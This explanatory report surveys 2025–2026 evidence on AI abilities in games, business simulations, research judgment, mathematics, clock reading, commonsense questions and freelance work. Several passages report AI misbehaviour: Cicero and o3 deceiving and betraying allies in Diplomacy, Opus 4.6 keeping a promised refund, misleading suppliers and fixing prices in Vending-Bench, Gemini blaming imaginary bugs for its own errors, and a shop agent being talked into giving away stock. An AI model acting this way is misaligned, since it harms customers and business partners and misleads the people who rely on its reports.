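Ten months later, the best models played at the level of strong amateurs. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) had models play 32 games each against eight chess programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 2201 and GPT-5.6 Sol 2071 on the scale of another site, Lichess, where the median grandmaster is rated 2730. By the rating formula, Gemini would score about 4.5 points in 100 games against that grandmaster. Stockfish, a leading chess program, is rated 2838 on the same scale when limited to 3,000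 positions per move. It normally examines millions per second (Kelly, 2026, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*).

Bhaskar and colleagues also asked each model for its plan, meaning the moves it expected both sides to make. In 1,000 positions from human games, Gemini's first move avoided a serious mistake 89% of the time, but its full plan did so only 63% of the time.

chessbenchllm, a hobby website, has tested newer models. Each model sees the position, the earlier moves and its own previous reasoning, and replies with one move. If the move is illegal, it gets one more chance before it loses the game. These are some of the ratings from mid-November 2026:

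| Model | Released | Rating | 95% interval | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium effort | November 2026 | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | September 2026 | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high effort | November 2026 | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | September 2023 | 1643 | 1545–1741 | 118 |
| GPT-5.5, high effort | April 2026 | 378 | 258–498 | 38 |

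The intervals are wide, and the setup matters. GPT-5.6 Sol has a rating of 1587 here, almost 500 points lower than in the study by Bhaskar and colleagues, although the opponents and the Lichess scale also differ. The gap at the bottom of the table is too large for such differences to explain. chessbenchllm assigns a rating of 400 to a program that moves at random, so GPT-5.5 played no better than chance, while a much weaker general model from 2023 played like a decent amateur.

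Skill at chess therefore seems to depend heavily on whether a model's training happened to include enough of it. Models trained specifically for chess support this. A fairly ordinary language model in *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) reached an estimated rating of 2630. Bhaskar and colleagues reached 2697 with QUEEN, a model with about four billion weights, a tiny fraction of a leading model's size. However, QUEEN's language model also uses the internal signals of an existing chess network. After the first round of training, QUEEN's rating was 1782 with that network and 514 without it.

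### Other games

In 2025, Google DeepMind and the data science site Kaggle started Game Arena, a set of public tournaments in which AI models compete against one another. According to Chessdom, models in the first chess contests received only text input, had no tools, and had nobody to check that their moves were legal. OpenAI's o3 won the exhibition event that August, beating Grok 4 in the final (Chess.com, *OpenAI's o3 Crushes Grok 4 In Final*). By February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the chess rankings.

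That month the organizers added poker and Werewolf, a game in which some players have to lie about who they are. The two Gemini models led at Werewolf too. These rankings compare language models only with one another, so they don't show how a model would do against good human players or a specialized poker program.

The small video games of ARC-AGI-3 also have fixed rules, but the player has to discover them. By the scores given earlier, the newest models have nearly mastered these games when the surrounding software preserves their reasoning from one move to the next. Working out unfamiliar rules is no longer much of an obstacle, at least in games this small.

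## How well does AI pursue open-ended strategies?

Language models can now negotiate, keep a simulated shop profitable for a year, and choose experiments more efficiently than human experts. They do worse when customers try to trick them, or when success depends on expert opinion.

### Dealing with other parties

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War and compete for 34 supply centers. Whoever holds 18 wins. All units are equally strong, so an attack on an occupied province needs support from other units, which often belong to another player. Players negotiate privately at the start of each turn, then write their orders in secret. All orders take effect at once, so players learn whether the others have kept their promises only when they can no longer change their own orders.

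Cicero, which Meta presented in *Science* in November 2022, was the first program to play the full game of Diplomacy, including the negotiation, at a strong human level. It played 40 anonymous online games against 82 people and sent 5,277 messages. Its average score was 25.8%, about twice its opponents' 12.4%, and it ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game.

Cicero joined a language model to a separate planning module, which worked in a loop during each negotiation:

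1. A network predicts every player's likely orders from the board and the conversation so far.
2. The planning module improves these predictions by working out how each player would respond to the others.
3. From the result, Cicero picks its own orders and the orders it would like from the player it is writing to. Meta calls this pair an "intent".
4. The language model writes a message that fits the intent. It learned to do this from about 40,000 human games, in which another program had labeled messages with the orders the writer probably had in mind.
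5. Filters throw out messages that make no sense, contradict the intent or give away too much.

The second step has to balance strong play against human play. A program that practices only against copies of itself may settle on habits that people don't share, which is fatal in a game that depends on allies. In simplified form, the module gives each possible set of orders a this probability:

P(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ)

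Here τ(a) is the probability that a person would choose a, Q(a) is the expected score of a, and λ sets how closely the module follows human habits. Suppose people in some position support their ally 80% of the time and attack them 20% of the time, and the expected scores are 0.30 for supporting and 0.35 for attacking. With λ = 0.5, the module attacks 22% of the time, close to the human rate. With λ = 0.05 it attacks 40% of the time, and with λ = 0.01, 97%.

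Much of Cicero's success seems to have come from this module. For *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) ran two dozen further games with people. Cicero consistently outplayed them, but it was poor at persuasion and deception. It was also not always honest, although Meta had designed it to be. A 2023 survey of AI deception by Park and colleagues describes a game in which Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move against England and then promised to protect England.

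General language models can now play Diplomacy without a planning module. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy et al., 2025) described the board in text that even a model with 24 billion parameters could follow for a whole game. Larger models played better. In public games that Duffy organized in 2025, o3 was the most successful, largely through deceit. It drew Claude Opus 4 into a coalition with the prospect of a four-way draw, which the rules did not allow, and later betrayed Claude. The models only played one another, so these games don't show how well they would do against the human players Cicero faced.

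In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated international crises. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and an action. The action did not have to match the signal, so a model could bluff. The available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

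At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model chose any of the eight options for giving ground. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost them all. When it knew which turn a game would end on, it escalated sharply and won three-quarters of the time.

The comparison between games with and without a deadline is probably the most useful part, since the same model faced the same kind of crisis with one condition changed. It suggests that a model's caution in one version of a scenario is a poor guide to how it will behave in the next. The 95% figure is harder to interpret because no lives were at stake, the models may well have treated the simulation as a game to win, and the rules included accidents that made some actions more violent than intended. Without people playing the same games, we can't tell how much of the escalation came from the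 models and how much from the rules.

An earlier study, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024), compared 214 national security experts with language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models, which are now several generations old, broadly agreed with the experts but differed on many individual decisions and could be more aggressive.

### Running a business

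Running a shop also involves dealing with other parties, but it has no turns or final round. In the first phase of Project Vend, in spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month, and the business's value fell from about $1,000 to under $800.

Claude failed in odd ways when running the shop. Toner recounts that a customer offered $100 for drinks that cost $15, and Claude said only that it would consider the offer. It sometimes told customers to send payment to an account it had made up. When employees asked for tungsten cubes, it started selling metal objects without looking up what they cost, and lost money on them. It once told someone it would be waiting by the shop in a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

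In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer Claude models had better tools for tracking customers and stock. The shop expanded to other cities and mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, but this helped little because that agent approved most requests for lenient treatment. A procedure that made the shopkeeper check costs and delivery times before quoting a price helped more.

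The shopkeeper was still easy to persuade. It was ready to sign a contract for future deliveries of onions at a fixed price until someone pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. When the *Wall Street Journal* tried a similar machine in its newsroom, reporters persuaded the agent to give away its stock and buy a PlayStation, and the business ended up more than $1,000 in debt. Some reporters forged documents from a board of directors to remove the AI chief executive. Customers this determined are rare, but any shop that answers messages from strangers will attract some.

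Andon Labs, which ran the shop with Anthropic, also makes a simulated version, Vending-Bench. In the first edition, from February 2025, a model starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to keep a vending machine running. It finds suppliers by email, orders stock and sets prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock over five runs, compared with $844 for a person who tried once. But every model failed in some runs, often after misreading a delivery date. In one, Claude decided the business had closed, noticed it was still being charged the daily fee, and tried to report the charge to the FBI. These failures did not cluster around when the context window filled up, so a lack of memory was probably not the main cause.

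*Vending-Bench 2*, from November 2025, has AI models run a simulated vending machine business for a year, dealing with suppliers who overcharge, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end. Gemini 3 Pro averaged about $5,500 that month, and Claude Opus 4.6 about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy could earn about $63,000. Models can evidently run the business sensibly for a year, but even Opus 4.6 earned only about an eighth of that estimate.

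The bank balance also doesn't show how the model earned the money. Opus 4.6 told a customer a refund was coming and then kept the money. It also misled suppliers about its dealings with their competitors, and in a version with several competing machines it organized price-fixing. A real business that did this might profit at first and later be sued.

When an AI model does poorly at a business task, trouble using the computer can look like poor business sense. In AI Village, a public project, several models each get a computer and share a goal for weeks at a time. In one round they competed to sell merchandise online. According to Toner, they sold some, and Gemini afterward wrote a blog post about the technical bugs that had held it back, such as a "publish" button that did not respond. All but one of the bugs were imaginary, because Gemini had been clicking in the wrong place. These were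 2025 models, so the example is not evidence of how well current models click.

Mollick (2026) describes a more recent test in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. Fable 5.2 planned a business well, but it did not get to run it. Mollick says such a model is "almost" artificial general intelligence, which he defines as matching most human experts at most intellectual work one can do on a computer. He writes that the remaining weaknesses have become harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or made-up facts.

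In his definition, Mollick deliberately leaves out dealing with the physical world and with other people. Those are large parts of running a business, and they are where Claude's shop got into trouble. The test is therefore good evidence about how well Fable plans on paper, but it gives very little indication of whether the business would have made money.

### Directing research

Research has a similar division between deciding what to do and doing it. Researchers call the first part "taste". *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) defines taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. The benchmark covers only the last two, since it gives the model a problem and measures how efficiently the model makes progress.

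TasteVal has eight open-ended tasks typical of AI research. In each one, the model being tested proposes an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it and reports the results, and the model decides what to try next. Every model works with the same coding agent, so better programming skill gives a model no advantage. A run ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a specialized AI chip, or after 120 hours of elapsed time.

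The measure of taste is a ratio:

multiplier = computing the expert needed / computing the model needed to reach the same score

Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt on each task for comparison. A model's multiplier is the number of chip-hours the expert needed to reach a score divided by the number the model needed to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, so it would need about 17 chip-hours to match a score that took an expert 40. Its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts' runs.

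With only eight tasks, the 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, so Opus 5.5 may be barely ahead of the experts or far ahead of them. The trend is also unclear because it depends on the measure. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But when Sherburn measured the final score instead, performance doubled every 14.6 months, with no speedup. Newer models seem to reach a decent result much sooner, but the quality of their final results doesn't seem to be improving any faster than before.

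METR found something similar when it compared what people and agents achieve for the same money. Agents did better on budgets below what METR calls the "expenditure horizon", where the two do equally well, and people did better above it. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the test was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and the time of the study, volunteers cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 recorded steps.

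METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the work behind each step. Both methods gave roughly 16 hours of human work for each 1% gain in speed, or about $2,500 at METR's rate of $150 an hour. Most of that time went into ideas that failed. METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up an already highly optimized version. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. People would have gained about 4% for $10,000 at the estimated rate.

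The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. These figures are rough. METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain, and if that estimate averages in the easier early gains, it understates what people would cost now. The Decoder also reports that the contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the models' ideas could in principle go into the project, though many were not very original. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 have since had several successors, so the dollar figures are probably out of date.

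*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested the choice between whole research projects, which neither of the other tests covers. A model reads two proposals for AI safety research and predicts which one experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, while the researchers were right an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as guessing, although both are very strong agents.

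Such a test is hard to build because experts disagree. Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each proposal. At first, they agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Some had disagreed about whether a technique would work, while others had misread the text. Agreement rose to 68% among the judgments they made after discussion and felt strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs with such judgments and a score gap of at least two points, and limited how often any one proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs.

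The human agreement figure of 77% is an estimate, because many pairs combine proposals that different people had scored. For each proposal, Baig and colleagues randomly drew one of the scores given by two researchers who had not discussed it with the original judge. Suppose the original judge preferred X to Y, and the other researchers gave X scores of 4 and 3 and Y scores of 4 and 2. Of the four possible draws, two favor X, one favors Y and one is a tie, which does not count, so the agreement is two-thirds. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

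Random guessing on 92 pairs has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 92), or about 5 percentage points. Scores between 40% and 60% are therefore hard to distinguish from luck, and nearly every model in the study scored in that range. Fable 5 is at the upper edge of the range, but two results suggest that it has some skill. Its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer, and it reached 69% on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions.

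Fable 5 seems to have done very badly on the remaining 18 pairs. It was right on only about four of them, if the two accuracy figures come from the same runs. In these pairs, both proposals respond to the same question, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed a test for. The researchers and the models had the same instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the question still seemed to drive 42% of the models' judgments on these pairs, compared with 5% on the others. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on the 18 pairs rose by 17 points. Training to follow instructions may be part of the cause, since a model that has learned to give people what they ask for could easily mistake the proposal that best answers the question for the best proposal.

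Swapping the order of two proposals could also change a model's stated probability by up to 25 points. Examples of the researchers' past preferences helped some models but not others, and the models often used them to infer which techniques a particular researcher liked. The study dates from August 2026, so it does not cover Fable 5.2.

METR's judgment tasks from November 2026 support the same conclusion, though accounts of them seem to conflict. The report by Kinniment and colleagues includes a task in which models design new tests of AI systems and METR's researchers score the designs. According to Newsroom America, METR's employees considered none of the designs useful. The same article reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 reach a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

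Both statements could be true. A design that just meets a standard for competent work may still not be worth a month of a researcher's time to build. Reaching the "bar" shows that the models have improved, but without useful designs, the improvement has not yet saved METR any work. The two statements would contradict each other if "useful" and "above the bar" meant the same thing, but the word "borderline" makes that reading less likely.

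In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In September, METR (2026) had also used a set of rated arguments, along with a low-budget version of the speedrun, to assess Opus 5.5 before its release. Matt Putz, one of the report's contributors, expects trends on such hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

Results inside companies are closer to those of TASTE than to those of TasteVal. At OpenAI, agents' success rates range from 25% to 79% depending on the type of research task, and TechRadar reports that the agents still struggle with research judgment and planning experiments.

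### Why the results differ

An AI that designs experiments better than experts but can't recognize a good research proposal sounds contradictory. The tests differ in how soon the planner learns that it was wrong, in how they score the result, and in who has to carry out the plan:

| Test | Feedback during the task | Score | Who carries out the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero's games | After every turn | Rules of the game | Cicero |
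| Vending-Bench 2 | Daily sales | Bank balance | The model, in a simulation |
| Project Vend | Sales and complaints | Profit or loss | The model, with human helpers |
| Mollick's business plan | None from the market | One expert's opinion | Nobody |
| TasteVal | After every experiment | Number set by the task | A separate coding agent |
| TASTE | None | Researchers' preferences | Nobody |

Feedback probably explains much of the difference between the two research benchmarks. In TasteVal, a model with a mediocre first idea can test it, learn from the poor result and keep adjusting its approach. In TASTE, it has to predict how an expert would judge a project before anyone has done the work, and it never finds out whether it was right. People find this hard too, as the 53% agreement before discussion shows.

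The two scores also mean different things. A model can beat every expert on TasteVal because the task itself determines how good a result is. On TASTE, the experts' preferences are the correct answers, so a model with better judgment than the experts would lose points wherever it disagreed with them. The models often changed their answers when the proposals swapped places, so their low scores probably don't hide superior judgment. But TASTE couldn't detect such judgment if a model had it. That would require carrying out both proposals in a sample of pairs and comparing the results, which would be slow and expensive.

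Execution explains the difference between Mollick's result and Project Vend's. Many of Claude's costliest mistakes in the shop had little to do with its overall plan. Selling whatever customers ask for is a reasonable strategy, as long as the shopkeeper checks the cost of items such as tungsten cubes. Such mistakes weren't possible in Mollick's test, and in TasteVal another agent does most of the work that could produce them.

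Some of the contrast may also be due to progress between models. The shop's worst failures involved Claude Sonnet 3.7, while Mollick tested a model released more than a year and a half later. Letting Fable 5.2 run the business it planned, with real customers including reporters, would test this.

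## Which tasks are easy and which are hard for current models?

Models now prove theorems that defeated mathematicians for generations, and they outscore experts on science exams. They are much weaker at reading clock faces and at finishing the kinds of projects that clients commission from freelancers. Tasks that look similar to a person can produce very different results:

| Task | AI result | Human result | Model | Date |
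|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard mathematics problems (FrontierMath Tier 4) | 97.6% | – | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 |
| Open mathematics problems | 372 of 4,000, fully or in part | All unsolved | Unreleased OpenAI model | October 2026 |
| Expert questions in many fields (Humanity's Last Exam) | 74.2% | – | Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 93% | 81.2% | Best model | 2025 |
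| Research with scientific papers (PaperArena) | 38.8% | 83.5% | Best team of agents | By April 2026 |
| Analog clocks (ClockBench) | 50.1% | 90.1% | GPT-5.4 High | April 2026 |
| The car wash question | 0 of 10 | 71.5% | GPT-5.2 | February 2026 |
| The car wash question | 10 of 10 | 71.5% | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 |
| Freelance projects (Remote Labor Index) | 15.8% | The standard for comparison | Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 |

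A dash marks a test without a comparable human score. Most of the low scores belong to models that have since had successors.

### Mathematics and code

The best score on Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath mathematics benchmark, was about 5% in July 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% and Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Models still have some room to improve on Humanity's Last Exam. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools, while the best model of early 2025 scored 8%.

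Unlike these two tests, open problems have no answer key, so a model can't succeed by remembering the answer. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four.

OpenAI released the largest batch of results on October 6, covering 372 of the 4,000 math problems it had given to an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports full solutions for 63% of the 372 and solutions of special cases for another 27%. OpenAI later withdrew three proofs and repaired 14. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use.

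The 63% amounts to some 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems the model attempted. That is impressive for problems nobody had solved, but most were still too hard. OpenAI has not disclosed which ones, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), so nobody outside the company can say what kind of mathematics is difficult for the model.

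Only 78 of the 372 results (21%) were counterexamples, which disprove a general statement with a single exception. This goes against the suspicion that AI mainly finds counterexamples because they suit a patient search. djbinder found about the same share among AI results on the 300 most-mentioned problems, and a slightly higher share, a quarter, among human results of the past decade.

Proving a theorem has turned out to be easier than explaining it. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers thin out along the number line and had been open for 167 years. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge chose the approach and steered Claude toward a simpler version of the problem, and Claude supplied key steps that he does not yet fully understand. The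 proof is written in Lean, a program that rejects any logical step that doesn't follow. Lean can certify a proof that nobody understands, but a person still has to check that the theorem stated in the file is the intended one.

Programming has advanced similarly. TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* reports that an Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 for a prototype operating system. More than 1,000 agents wrote, tested and reviewed code for eight days, and the result boots and runs. Models are also good at finding mistakes in other people's code. The Next Web reports that in October 2026 the makers of PHP, a language used by an estimated 70% of websites, fixed two critical security flaws that researchers had reported after audits with OpenAI and Google models.

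### Science exams and scientific work

A model that answers graduate-level science questions better than most experts may still be unable to do research, though a person who answers them that well usually can. R&D World summarizes several examples from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, a yearly survey of the field. On GPQA, a test of hard science questions that need several steps of reasoning, the best model of 2025 scored 93%, compared with an expert baseline of 81.2%. Leading models also beat human chemists, on average, on ChemBench, a set of chemistry questions.

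Yet the best systems scored below 20% on ReplicationBench, which tests whether they can reproduce the results of whole astrophysics papers. On PaperArena, the best multi-agent system scored 38.8%, less than half the score of experts with doctorates. An exam question usually contains everything needed to answer it, whereas reproducing a paper requires working out the method used, running the analysis and noticing when a number looks wrong. A mistake at any stage can spoil the result.

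Agents have become much better at long programming tasks since the AI Index came out in April 2026. Because such tasks make up much of the work in replication, the replication scores have probably risen, but it is unclear by how much.

The evidence on medical AI has the same problem. Of more than 500 clinical AI studies, nearly half relied on exam-style questions and only 5% used real clinical data. So most of what researchers know about AI's medical ability is about the kind of task models do best.

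### Charts, clocks and robots

Models can read scientific images well. On MMMU, a benchmark of questions about diagrams, charts, tables and equations, the best models scored within 0.4 percentage points of the best human experts. Models have had much more trouble reading clock faces, which look like some of the simplest diagrams.

ClockBench, a benchmark by Alek Safar, has 720 questions about 180 specially drawn clocks. According to ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, a model first has to decide whether a clock shows a valid time and, if so, read it. In other questions, it has to add or subtract time, turn one hand by a given angle, or convert the time to another time zone. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* reports that in the first results, the best of 11 models scored 13.3%, while five people averaged 89.1%. The top score later rose to 39.4%, and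 then to the 50.1% in the AI Index.

*AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time* (Agarwal, 2026) names GPT-5.4 High as the best model in the Index at this task and Claude Opus 4.6 as the worst. Yet METR credits Opus 4.6 with finishing software tasks of about twelve hours, so skill at long programming tasks is evidently a poor predictor of skill at reading clocks.

Longer reasoning did not improve scores on the earlier leaderboard and may have lowered them. Qwen3-VL, the Chinese model at the top, scored 39.4% in its ordinary version and 14.4% in its reasoning version. GPT-5 scored 32.8% as a chat model and 11.1% at high reasoning effort. The versions may differ in other ways, but the pattern fits a suggestion on ClockBench's site that the task requires reasoning about the picture, while models reason in text.

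Measuring time can be as hard for current models as reading a clock. R&D World describes a video in which someone asks ChatGPT's voice mode to time a mile run, stops the timing after a few seconds, and is told that the run took 10 minutes and 12 seconds. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the voice model had no tool for starting a timer and that a fix might take another year. The confident wrong answer is a more serious fault than the missing timer, because the user gets no warning of the error.

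Physical work was the original example in Moravec's paradox, and language models have recently improved at it. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Anthropic's account of Fable 5.2 controlling robots to solve a puzzle cube, unscrew a bottle cap and draw a picture. On RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 beat other leading models and most systems built to control robots.

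That is a big improvement on the robot arms that took hours to pick up a few blocks, but it doesn't show that a robot could tidy a kitchen. Anthropic's examples are separate, well-defined tasks, and a video of successes doesn't show how often the robot fails. In a home, a robot would also have to deal with unfamiliar objects and people who get in its way, and it couldn't undo some mistakes, such as dropping a glass.

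### Walk or drive?

In February 2026, a question about a car wash spread across social media. Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 meters away. Should they walk or drive? They should drive, because the car has to be there.

Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, asked each model whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. On the first try, 42 models wrongly answered "walk". He then asked each model ten more times. Five models were right every time, 15 were right sometimes, and 33 were never right. The five included Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, but also Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and much older model. GPT-5.2 was wrong all ten times. The usual reason given for walking was that 50 meters is a short distance and walking saves fuel. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended walking to the car wash and then driving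 the car through it.

Only 71.5% of 10,000 people chose the correct answer, "drive", when asked the same question with two buttons to choose from. GPT-5, with seven correct answers out of ten, was about as accurate as people, and seven models did better. Nearly every model still did badly given how easy the question looks.

A model may give the right answer for the wrong reason. Sonar Pro, from the search company Perplexity, chose driving on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing food to replace them causes pollution. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general problem. A model may answer "drive" because it has inferred that the car must be there, or because driving seems the safer answer to any such question. Removing the hidden condition can show which. If the person only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, the answer should change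 to "walk".

Li and colleagues built 100 pairs of everyday questions on this principle. Within each pair, the wording is almost identical. In one, a couch, which is too heavy to carry, becomes a lamp. They kept a pair only if at least four of five human raters agreed on the right action in each version. They then asked ten models every question seven times and calculated a measure of selectivity:

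S = p_A − p_R

Here p_A is how often the model chooses the action that the hidden condition calls for when the condition applies, and p_R is how often it chooses that action when the condition is gone. A model that always says "drive" has p_A = 1 and p_R = 1, so S = 0. These are some of the results:

| | Condition applies (p_A) | Condition removed (p_R) | Selectivity (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
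| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

Opus 4.6 never missed a condition, but almost a fifth of the time it applied one that had been removed. It would have scored perfectly and ranked first on an ordinary test, but it ranks fourth of ten on selectivity. The human figures make people look somewhat better than they are, because the same ratings were used to decide which questions to keep.

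Questions like the car wash one, in which an object must be at the destination, remained the hardest. On average, models chose the right action 73% of the time when such a condition applied, compared with 92% or more for every other kind of condition. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tires put on a car, they said "drive" only 46% of the time. These tests used models available in July 2026, so Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra may do better.

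To find out how the distance affects the answer, Li and colleagues examined seven models whose weights are public. For these, they could read off the exact probability of each answer and compute a score:

s = ln p(walk) − ln p(drive)

A positive score means that the model prefers walking. The study varied the distance to the car wash from 10 meters to 100 kilometers and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is fine if the shop is near. A model that understood that the car has to be at the car wash should prefer driving at any distance, so its score should stay below zero. In every model, the score instead fell with distance along nearly the same curve as for the coffee shop, and the need for the car only lowered that curve by a roughly fixed amount.

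Suppose a model's score for walking to a nearby coffee shop is +6, and the need for the car lowers it by 4. The score for walking to the car wash is then +2, so the model answers "walk". Six of the seven models followed this pattern and switched to driving only at some distance between 200 meters and 3 kilometers. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, had a score of only +0.9 for walking to a coffee shop 10 meters away. The need for the car lowered this by about 2.5, to −1.6, so it answered correctly even though the condition affected its score in the same way as the other models' scores.

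Better prompts seemed to solve the problem at first. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tested several prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.5, asking the question 20 times with each. The model never answered correctly when given the question alone. It was right 85% of the time when the prompt made it set out the situation and the task before choosing an action. Adding only details about the user's car and where it was parked raised accuracy from zero to 30%.

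But *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up study, found that the same structure worked only 0 to 30% of the time inside a longer prompt from a real product, where it competed with other instructions. Li and colleagues tried three kinds of prompt meant to help on four models, and only one of the twelve combinations clearly improved selectivity, by 0.04. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions first made it more likely to apply conditions that weren't there.

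### Failures that have been fixed

Other famous failures have largely disappeared from leading models. In 2024, models often miscounted the r's in "strawberry" and said that 9.11 was larger than 9.9. djbinder recalls that a few years ago people mocked the best models because they couldn't multiply numbers consistently.

Writing out their reasoning helped models avoid many of these errors. A model receives "strawberry" as a few word fragments, so the letters are not separate in its input. If it first writes out s, t, r, a, w, b, e, r, r, y, it can count the r's in its own text. It can also rewrite 9.9 as 9.90 before comparing it with 9.11, which avoids treating the numbers like software versions, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. Writing out the steps helps with long multiplication too. Models that can run code can do any of these tasks more easily with a one-line program.

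Models can also stop failing a question because it became famous. Once thousands of people have posted the right answer, new models learn it from the web, and companies can train on it directly, so new questions of the same kind are a better test than the original. Models pass this test on letter counting, because spelling out works for any word, but the July models still got more than a quarter of questions similar to the car wash one wrong on average.

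### Whole jobs

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects that professionals were paid to complete. It has 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. They include architecture, video, music, data analysis and web design. Human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects in which they find the agent's at least as good.

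The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out. By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, or about 38 projects. The increase took less than eight months. The agents had up to 24 hours per project and a computer with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent criticized each draft until it accepted the work or the budget ran out. The budget was usually $50, but $150 for Fable 5.

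One client wanted to see their engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's design looked far better than earlier attempts, but up close the prongs around the stone were crudely rounded. Another client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was misshapen and had no surface textures.

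The Center for AI Safety thinks using professional software is one of agents' weakest skills, and its attempt to automate the judging supports this. The AI judge had to open both pieces of work in the right programs and inspect them as a client would. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as the human judges did. It ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help track progress, but a client who relied on it would accept a lot of bad work.

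Agents' success on the index did not fall as the time a professional had needed went up, contrary to what METR's results might suggest. Agents could not do some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music or trying out a video game in real time, but they finished in minutes some programming and digital art that would have taken a person hours. A time horizon is therefore a poor summary of ability across such varied work.

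Even a high score would not mean that AI could replace freelancers. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) argues that the projects are well defined and mostly self-contained. A freelancer also has to find out what the client wants and cope when the client changes their mind.

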